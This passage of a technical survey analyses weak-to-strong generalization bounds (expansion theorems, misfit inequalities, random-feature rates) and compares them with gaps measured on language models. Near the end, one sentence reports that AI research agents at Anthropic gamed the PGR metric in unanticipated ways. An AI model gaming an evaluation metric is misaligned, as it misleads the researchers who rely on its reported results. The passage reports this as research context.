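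Lang and colleagues measured c₁ and c₂ with the same five students. Each labelled review's unlabelled neighbour is a paraphrase of it without trigger words, produced by the first of the two rewriting steps used for c_gb.

The next table combines their measurements with bounds recalculated from them. The non-robust mass is zero and q plays no role.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
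| Expansion to good points, c₁ | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion to bad points, c₂ | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Teacher error α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Largest D in five runs | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Theorem B.3 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Theorem 4.2, smaller constant used twice | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Theorem B.2, recalculated | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Theorem B.2, as reported | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Student error on unlabelled reviews, worst run | 0.16 | 0.29 |
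| Student error on unlabelled reviews, mean | 0.142 | 0.251 |

The recalculated bounds differ slightly from the reported ones because the published inputs are rounded. The NeurIPS version has the same values.

The teacher has no error rate on reviews it did not label, so Lang and colleagues compare these bounds with a coin flip's error rate of one half. Theorems B.3 and 4.2 give bounds above one half for both classes. Only Theorem B.2, which uses separate constants, gives bounds below one half for both. Its bound is close to the worst student's error for positive reviews and more than twice that student's error for negative reviews.

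Averaging the reported bounds for labelled and unlabelled reviews, weighted by group size, gives a bound of about 0.34 on error over the whole test set. The students' average error was 0.18.

These numbers test the theory but could not be used to guarantee a bound on a new student's error. Lang and colleagues compute c₁ by dividing the share of good reviews whose paraphrase the student gets wrong by x, the share of unlabelled reviews it gets wrong. Computing c₁ this way therefore requires knowing x, the error the theorem is supposed to bound.

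### Why the bound for negative reviews is fragile

For the negative reviews, c₂α is 0.108 and c₁(1 − α) is 0.142. An increase of only 0.035 in D therefore moves the bound from a perfect student to one that gets every unlabelled review wrong. The rule labels about 1,000 negative test reviews, so this increase corresponds to 35 labelled reviews. Each additional disagreement raises the bound on the error for about 11,500 unlabelled reviews by almost three percentage points.

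If D rises from 0.12 to 0.13, the bound rises from 0.35 to 0.64. If D falls to 0.11, it falls to 0.06. A change of 0.01 is about one standard error for a share measured on 1,000 reviews. For the positive reviews, where the scale is 0.32 long, the same increase in D raises the bound only from 0.34 to 0.37.

Rounding alone makes the bound for negative reviews uncertain. With α at its unrounded value of 0.105, inputs that round to the published values give bounds from 0.26 to 0.62 for negative reviews and from 0.32 to 0.36 for positive reviews.

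The scale is short because c₁ is small, and c₁ was estimated from few reviews. The students got about 14% of the unlabelled negative reviews wrong, so a c₁ of 0.16 means they got only about 2% of the good reviews' paraphrases wrong. A review that called a film horrible is probably still clearly negative without the word. Screening the paraphrases may also have lowered c₁, as it probably lowered c_bg. If the estimate used the whole test set, 2% is about 20 reviews. If the students had got 16 wrong instead of 20, c₁ would be about 0.13, and D would be too high for the theorem to apply.

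The theorem's condition also limits ρ, the rate of inconsistent answers. For the negative reviews, with q = 0, ρ must be below 0.142 − 0.12, or about 0.022, so the theorem as stated gives no bound if more than 2.2% of the unlabelled reviews have a paraphrase on which the student changes its answer. For the positive reviews, the limit is about 0.21.

Theorem B.2 also adds a multiple of ρ to the bound. The published multiplier is

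1 + α / (c_min/c_max − 2α),

where c_min and c_max are the smaller and larger of the two constants. For the negative reviews, c_min/c_max is 0.16/0.98, or 0.163, which is below 2α = 0.22. The multiplier is then about −0.94, so a less consistent student would get a lower bound, which cannot be right.

The mistake is in the last simplification of the proof. The line before it gives the multiplier

c₁(1 − α) / (c₁ − (c₁ + c₂)α),

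which is about 4.1 for the negative reviews. Replacing this with the published expression is valid only if c_min/c_max exceeds 2α, a condition the theorem does not state. The positive reviews satisfy it, but the simplification is costly there, with a multiplier of 5.5 instead of 1.6. The NeurIPS version repeats both the multiplier and the condition on ρ. The error does not affect the reported bounds, because they set ρ to zero.

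The proof also works under a weaker condition than the published one,

D < c₁(1 − α)(1 − ρ − q).

With q = 0, this covers exactly the students for whom the corrected bound is below 1. For the negative reviews, it allows ρ up to about 0.16 instead of 0.022. But with a multiplier of 4.1, the bound exceeds one half once ρ passes 0.036. For the positive reviews, the bound stays below one half until ρ reaches about 0.10.

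## How much of the gap to the truth can be certified as closed

The certified share, (α − bound)/α, puts all the bounds for labelled examples on one scale. Below, the slack terms ρ and μ are zero, and the size threshold q is zero unless stated otherwise. The formulas rearrange the published bounds.

### The share each bound can certify

Theorem 4.3 of Wei and colleagues guarantees an error of at most 2α/(k − 1) before anyone has measured the student. Its certified share is

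(k − 3)/(k − 1),

which is 50% for k = 5 and 75% for k = 9. Because k cannot exceed 1/α, the share is at most (1 − 3α)/(1 − α).

Their Lemma 4.2 uses the student's measured disagreement D and certifies a share of

2 − D(k + 1)/(α(k − 1)).

The share of the gap that can be certified as closed grows as D falls. The constraint m ≥ ku − α in the lemma's proof keeps D from falling below α(1 − 1/k), where the share reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/k. For α = 0.2 and k = 5, the maximum would be 80%, at D = 0.16.

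No student that meets the lemma's assumptions can be certified at that 80%. By the sharper count, a fully robust student has D ≥ α whenever k exceeds 2, and at D = α the lemma gives only the 50% already guaranteed in advance. An inconsistent student can have a lower D, but its non-robust mass must then be at least (α − D)(k − 1)/k. This mass adds at least 2(α − D) to the bound, and when k is above 3, that is more than the lower D subtracts. Measuring D therefore never raises the certificate above the advance guarantee, though the lemma still covers networks that Theorem 4.3 does not.

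Theorem B.1 of Lang and colleagues certifies at most a share c_gb of the gap as closed, where c_gb is the good-to-bad constant. The certified share reaches this maximum when the student's D equals c_gb·α, the lowest value possible for a robust student, and falls linearly as D rises. The simpler Theorem 4.1 certifies a share of 3c_gb/2 − D/α, which is at most c_gb/2.

A bound based on bad-to-good expansion can certify that the whole gap is closed. If sets of bad points of every size have more than one good neighbour per bad point, the error bound is zero at D = α. If sets of up to a share q of the bad points are exempt from this condition, the largest share of the gap that can be certified as closed falls to 1 − q, and the share certified for a student with D = α is 1 − 2q.

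The table gives the largest certified share for each bound. The two columns for Theorem B.1 assume c_gb = 0.75, and the second is for a perfect student, whose D equals α.

| Teacher error α | Theorem 4.3 | Lemma 4.2, by its own constraint | Theorem B.1, any student | Theorem B.1, perfect student | Bad-to-good, all set sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89% | 95% | 75% | 48% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 90% | 75% | 45% | 100% |
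| 0.2 | 50% | 80% | 75% | 38% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 70% | 75% | 26% | 100% |
| 0.4 | none | none | 75% | 0% | 100% |

Theorem 4.1 would certify at most 37.5% in every row, and 12.5% for a perfect student with α up to 0.3.

The results in the columns require very different data. The 89% for Theorem 4.3 requires every small set to grow twentyfold, and the result in the last column fails if even one small group of bad points has no good neighbours. Theorem B.1 allows such groups, but its maximum is lower.

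These percentages limit how much of the gap can be certified as closed, not how much the student can close. A pretrained student may also get isolated bad points right from what it already knows about language. When α is 0.2, correcting those points moves the student from the 75% column to the 38% column, even though it has then closed the whole gap. On the film reviews, Theorem B.1 certified about half of the gap for one class and none for the other.

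### From certified share to performance gap recovered

If the same student model trained on true labels has error e*, a certified share s also guarantees a minimum performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR ≥ s/(1 − e*/α).

The student in the first table has α = 0.2 and D = 0.18. With c_gb = 0.75, its certified share is 53%. If e* is 0.04, its PGR is certified to be at least 0.66, and its actual PGR is 0.75.

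This conversion is safe for a bound evaluated on a trained student. It is not safe for Theorem 4.3, which assumes that a perfect student is among the candidates. A ceiling error above zero suggests that there is none, at least none that training can find. The trained student then has to be compared with the ceiling student instead. Allowing for the largest disagreement that student could have, its objective value gives

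e ≤ 2α/(k − 1) + [(k + 1)e* + 2kρ*]/(k − 1),

where ρ* is the ceiling student's non-robust mass. This version is not in the paper.

The extra term raises the bound substantially. Under expansion, a student that makes a few mistakes must be inconsistent near them, so ρ* is at least e*(k − 1)/k. For α = 0.2, k = 5 and e* = 0.04, ρ* is at least 0.032 and the bound is at least 0.24. This rules out the advance certificate of 50%, whereas the simple conversion would have given a PGR of 0.625.

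### Bounds that reward disagreement

Another family of theorems needs no neighbourhoods at all. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study models that predict a number, with squared error as the loss. The student keeps its pretrained network fixed and learns only a final layer. Write E_T for the teacher's mean squared error, E_S for the student's, and M for the misfit, the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. Their main theorem is

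E_S ≤ E_T − M.

The student improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The certified share of the squared error is M/E_T, which can be calculated without a constant like k or c_gb.

The proof uses Pythagoras's theorem for convex sets. It assumes that the student can represent the true function and that the functions the student can represent form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. Training picks the member of the set closest to the teacher. A small step from the student towards the truth stays inside the set, so it cannot bring the student closer to the teacher. The angle at the student between the teacher and the truth is therefore at least 90 degrees, which gives E_T ≥ E_S + M.

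In the example of the thousand positive reviews, let the true score of each be 1, and let the teacher score the 800 good reviews 1 and the 200 bad ones 0, so E_T = 0.2. Suppose the student cannot tell these reviews apart and so gives them all the same score. The score that best fits the teacher's labels is 0.8. The misfit is then 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and the student's error is 0.2² = 0.04. The theorem certifies 80% of the gap as closed, which is exactly the share the student has closed. If scores above one half count as positive, the student gets all 1,000 reviews right.

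Disagreement also limits how much the student can gain. By the triangle inequality for root-mean-square distances, E_S is at least (√E_T − √M)². With E_T = 0.2 and M = 0.05, the student's error must lie between 0.05 and 0.15, so it has closed between 25% and 75% of the gap. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a similar limit for classifiers that output probabilities, where the gain is at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement, measured by KL divergence. They conclude that the training objective probably constrains the improvement, since training reduces the disagreement.

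The misfit theorem's bound loosens considerably when its assumptions fail. If the best function in the student's class has a squared error of ε instead of zero, Charikar and colleagues add a term of order √ε to the bound. With the hidden constant set to 1, an ε of 0.01 adds 0.1. A finite sample of n weak labels adds terms that shrink only as n^(-1/4), so halving them takes sixteen times as much data.

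Later papers relax the assumptions one at a time. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* extends the inequality to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The extended inequality still requires a convex class that contains the truth, and the student has to minimise the KL divergence in the opposite direction from standard training. Ordinary classification layers do not form a convex class, so the student learns a weighted average of many layers, and the remaining error term shrinks as more layers are added. In the experiments, 100 layers were enough for the gain to follow the misfit closely.

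Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop both convexity and the assumption that the class contains the truth. They average over the randomness in training the two models and obtain E_S ≤ E_T − M plus an explicit residual. For squared loss the residual is

2 · √E_S · √R,

where R is the mean squared distance between the student and the average of all the teachers that could have led to that student. The residual vanishes if the student matches this average teacher. In an example with ridge regression, they show that this happens as the student grows.

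For a single fixed teacher, though, this generality leaves little to certify. The average teacher is then the teacher itself, so R equals M, and the inequality rearranges to √E_S ≤ √E_T + √M, which is the triangle inequality and holds for any student. Xu and colleagues do not discuss this case. Their result is informative about a training procedure that could have produced many different teachers, but much less so about one existing set of labels.

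### Why the two theories treat disagreement differently

A higher D always makes the guarantee worse in the expansion bounds, whereas a higher M makes it better in the misfit bounds. Both can be right because they compare different students.

With two possible labels, the student's gain is D − 2m, which is at most D, so no valid bound can certify a share of the gap above D/α. If the misfit theorem applied directly to labels, the gain would also be at least D. It would then equal D, meaning the student could make no new errors.

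It does not apply directly because a set of classifiers that output only labels is not convex. Averaging a classifier that outputs 1 with one that outputs 0 gives 0.5, which is not a label.

The misfit theorem also covers only the student that fits the teacher best. This student's remaining disagreement with the teacher is the part of the teacher's labels that the student's class cannot represent. Since the class can represent the truth, its inability to represent that part suggests that the part is error. A higher misfit then means that the student has avoided more of the teacher's error.

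A student that does not fit as well as it could has disagreement of another kind. Suppose the student with one score for all reviews used 0.3 instead of 0.8. Its misfit would be 0.41, and the misfit inequality would require a squared error of at most −0.21, but the actual error is 0.49. The expansion theorems have to allow for students like this one because they hold for every robust student with a given D. Their bounds therefore have to count any disagreement beyond what is necessary as new errors.

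Both theories support training the student to minimise disagreement with the teacher within a suitable class, but they differ on what a large remaining disagreement means. It is a good sign if it remains because the class cannot copy the teacher, but not if training stopped short or went astray. D does not distinguish between these cases. The theories coincide at D = c_gb·α, where a robust student's gain equals its disagreement.

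Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that gradient descent can produce the good kind of remainder in a classifier. Their teacher is a linear network that can do no better than chance on examples that contain only hard patterns, and their student is a two-layer network. With plenty of data, the student reaches nearly zero true error while disagreeing with a substantial share of the teacher's labels, so D is close to α. In their experiments, when training continued until the student fitted every label, its error rose back to about the teacher's level.

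Disagreement alone cannot show which kind a student has. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show this for students that project the teacher onto a set of functions that may not contain the truth. The gain is then the teacher error that the projection removes, minus the error the student would have with true labels. They construct two worlds with the same inputs, teacher predictions and student. For one teacher, the student's misfit is 1 in both worlds, but from teacher to student the squared error rises from 3.25 to 4.25 in the first world and falls from 11.25 to 8.25 in the second.

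No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish these worlds, so any certificate also needs outside information, either true labels or an assumption. The misfit theorem uses the assumption that the student's class contains the truth, and the expansion theorems use the value of α and the constants.

### How fast the student's error can fall

The size of the gain can be calculated for random-feature networks, which are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training only sets the output weights. The student has many more units than the teacher. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, show that if the teacher's squared error is L, the student's can fall to the order of L^1.49 with ReLU units, the standard kind, and to the order of L² with linear units. They also prove that the student's error is at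 least ¾L².

The square is easy to explain when the target is a single component of the data, scaled to have a mean square of 1. If a teacher fits the target as well as its width allows and has error L, it outputs the target multiplied by 1 − L, plus noise from its random units. A student that filters out all the noise still differs from the target by L times the target, so its squared error is L². Likewise, the student that scored every review 0.8 had an error of 0.2² under a teacher with an error of 0.2.

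Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, close the distance between 1.49 and 2 for ReLU networks with this kind of target. Their result assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, which their simulations support. It also requires stopping training at the right time, because the student learns the target first and the teacher's noise later, and becomes a copy of the teacher if training never stops.

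Targets with several components are harder, because each component has its own best stopping time. In one example with two components, the best possible student error is of order L^(5/3). In another, the teacher is too narrow to represent the smaller component. The student can remove noise but cannot recover a component the teacher never represented, so no stopping time improves on the teacher's error by more than a constant factor.

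Noise can also be filtered without early stopping. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train both models to convergence in linear regression and find that the student outperforms the teacher exactly when the number of weak labels lies in an intermediate range. The student learns too little from fewer labels and inherits the teacher's noise from more.

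In the best case, Theorem 4.3 also gives a quadratic bound, 2α²/(1 − α). The next table converts the rates to shares of the teacher's error, with the unknown constants in the two random-feature rates set to 1.

| Teacher error | Random features, L^1.49 | Random features, L² | Most a student can close, from ¾L² | Most Theorem 4.3 can certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 80% | 85% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 90% | 92.5% | 78% |
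| 0.01 | 90% | 99% | 99.25% | 98% |

The similarity of the last two columns is partly a coincidence. No student in the random-feature setting can do better than the random-feature limit, whereas the limit for Theorem 4.3 comes only from its published proof, as the version without α showed. The units also differ, because the random-feature columns measure squared error and the last column counts wrong labels. Finally, Theorem 4.3 stays on the quadratic curve only if the neighbourhoods grow as the teacher improves. In the random-feature results, the data stay the same and the teacher improves by becoming wider.

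### Gaps measured on language models

Recent methods report much higher PGRs than the roughly one half that Burns and colleagues found in 2023, but a high PGR can go with a small share of the gap to the truth. The share that a student has actually closed is

PGR × (1 − e*/α).

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tests students on text from a different source than their training data. With a Llama teacher of 1 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion, the compared methods had PGRs from −0.29 to 0.75. The best student was right on 71.1% of examples, against 68.2% for the teacher and 72.2% for the student trained on true labels. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, students solve mathematics problems, from school exercises (GSM8K) to competition questions (MATH), and several beat the model trained on true labels. The teachers'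 errors in the last three rows of the table are calculated from that paper's accuracies and PGRs.

| Teacher and student | Task | Teacher error | Best student error | PGR | Share of gap to truth closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B to 8B | Text classification | 0.318 | 0.289 | 0.75 | 9% |
| Qwen, 0.5B to 7B | Text classification | 0.337 | 0.299 | 0.86 | 11% |
| Llama, 8B to 70B | GSM8K | 0.252 | 0.185 | 1.21 | 27% |
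| DeepSeek | GSM8K | 0.516 | 0.271 | 0.90 | 48% |
| DeepSeek | MATH | 0.886 | 0.782 | 1.27 | 12% |

The last row has the highest PGR, but its student still gets 78% of the problems wrong. The ceiling was only about 20% accuracy, so there was little gap to recover.

The AI agents at Anthropic reached their PGR of 0.97 with a Qwen teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion, at a cost of about $18,000. The share of the gap to the truth that this closes depends on the ceiling's error. If that error were half the teacher's, a PGR of 0.97 would mean that the student had eliminated about 49% of the teacher's error. PGR can also be gamed, and according to Anthropic's technical account, the agents gamed it in ways the researchers had not anticipated.

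The expansion theorems can certify little in most of these experiments. They apply class by class, and in the mathematics tasks every possible answer is a separate class. Some of those classes will contain a single problem that the teacher gets wrong, which makes Theorem 4.3 inapplicable. Text classification suits the theorems better, but the teachers' error rates there are close to or above the limit of one third. For the Llama teacher, Theorem 4.3 could certify at most 7% of the gap as closed, and only if the errors were spread almost evenly over the classes. If the error rate in one class were 1.5 percentage points above average, the theorem would no longer apply. The ceiling model's error of 28% also makes it doubtful that a perfect student is among the candidates.

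Theorem B.1 leaves more room to certify a correction. If the error in each class equals the Llama teacher's average error and the student's D equals α, certifying any correction would require a c_gb above 0.65, and certifying the 9% that the student achieved would require about 0.69. Of the two values measured on film reviews, 0.85 is above both thresholds and 0.50 is below both.

The actual certified shares for these pairs of language models are unknown, because there appear to be no published estimates of their k, c_gb or c_bg. The film-review constants cannot be used instead, because expansion depends on the student as well as the data. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) evaluated hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models, and found that students began to outperform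 their teachers only after enough pretraining. A constant estimated for one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for a later one, even with the same teacher and the same texts.
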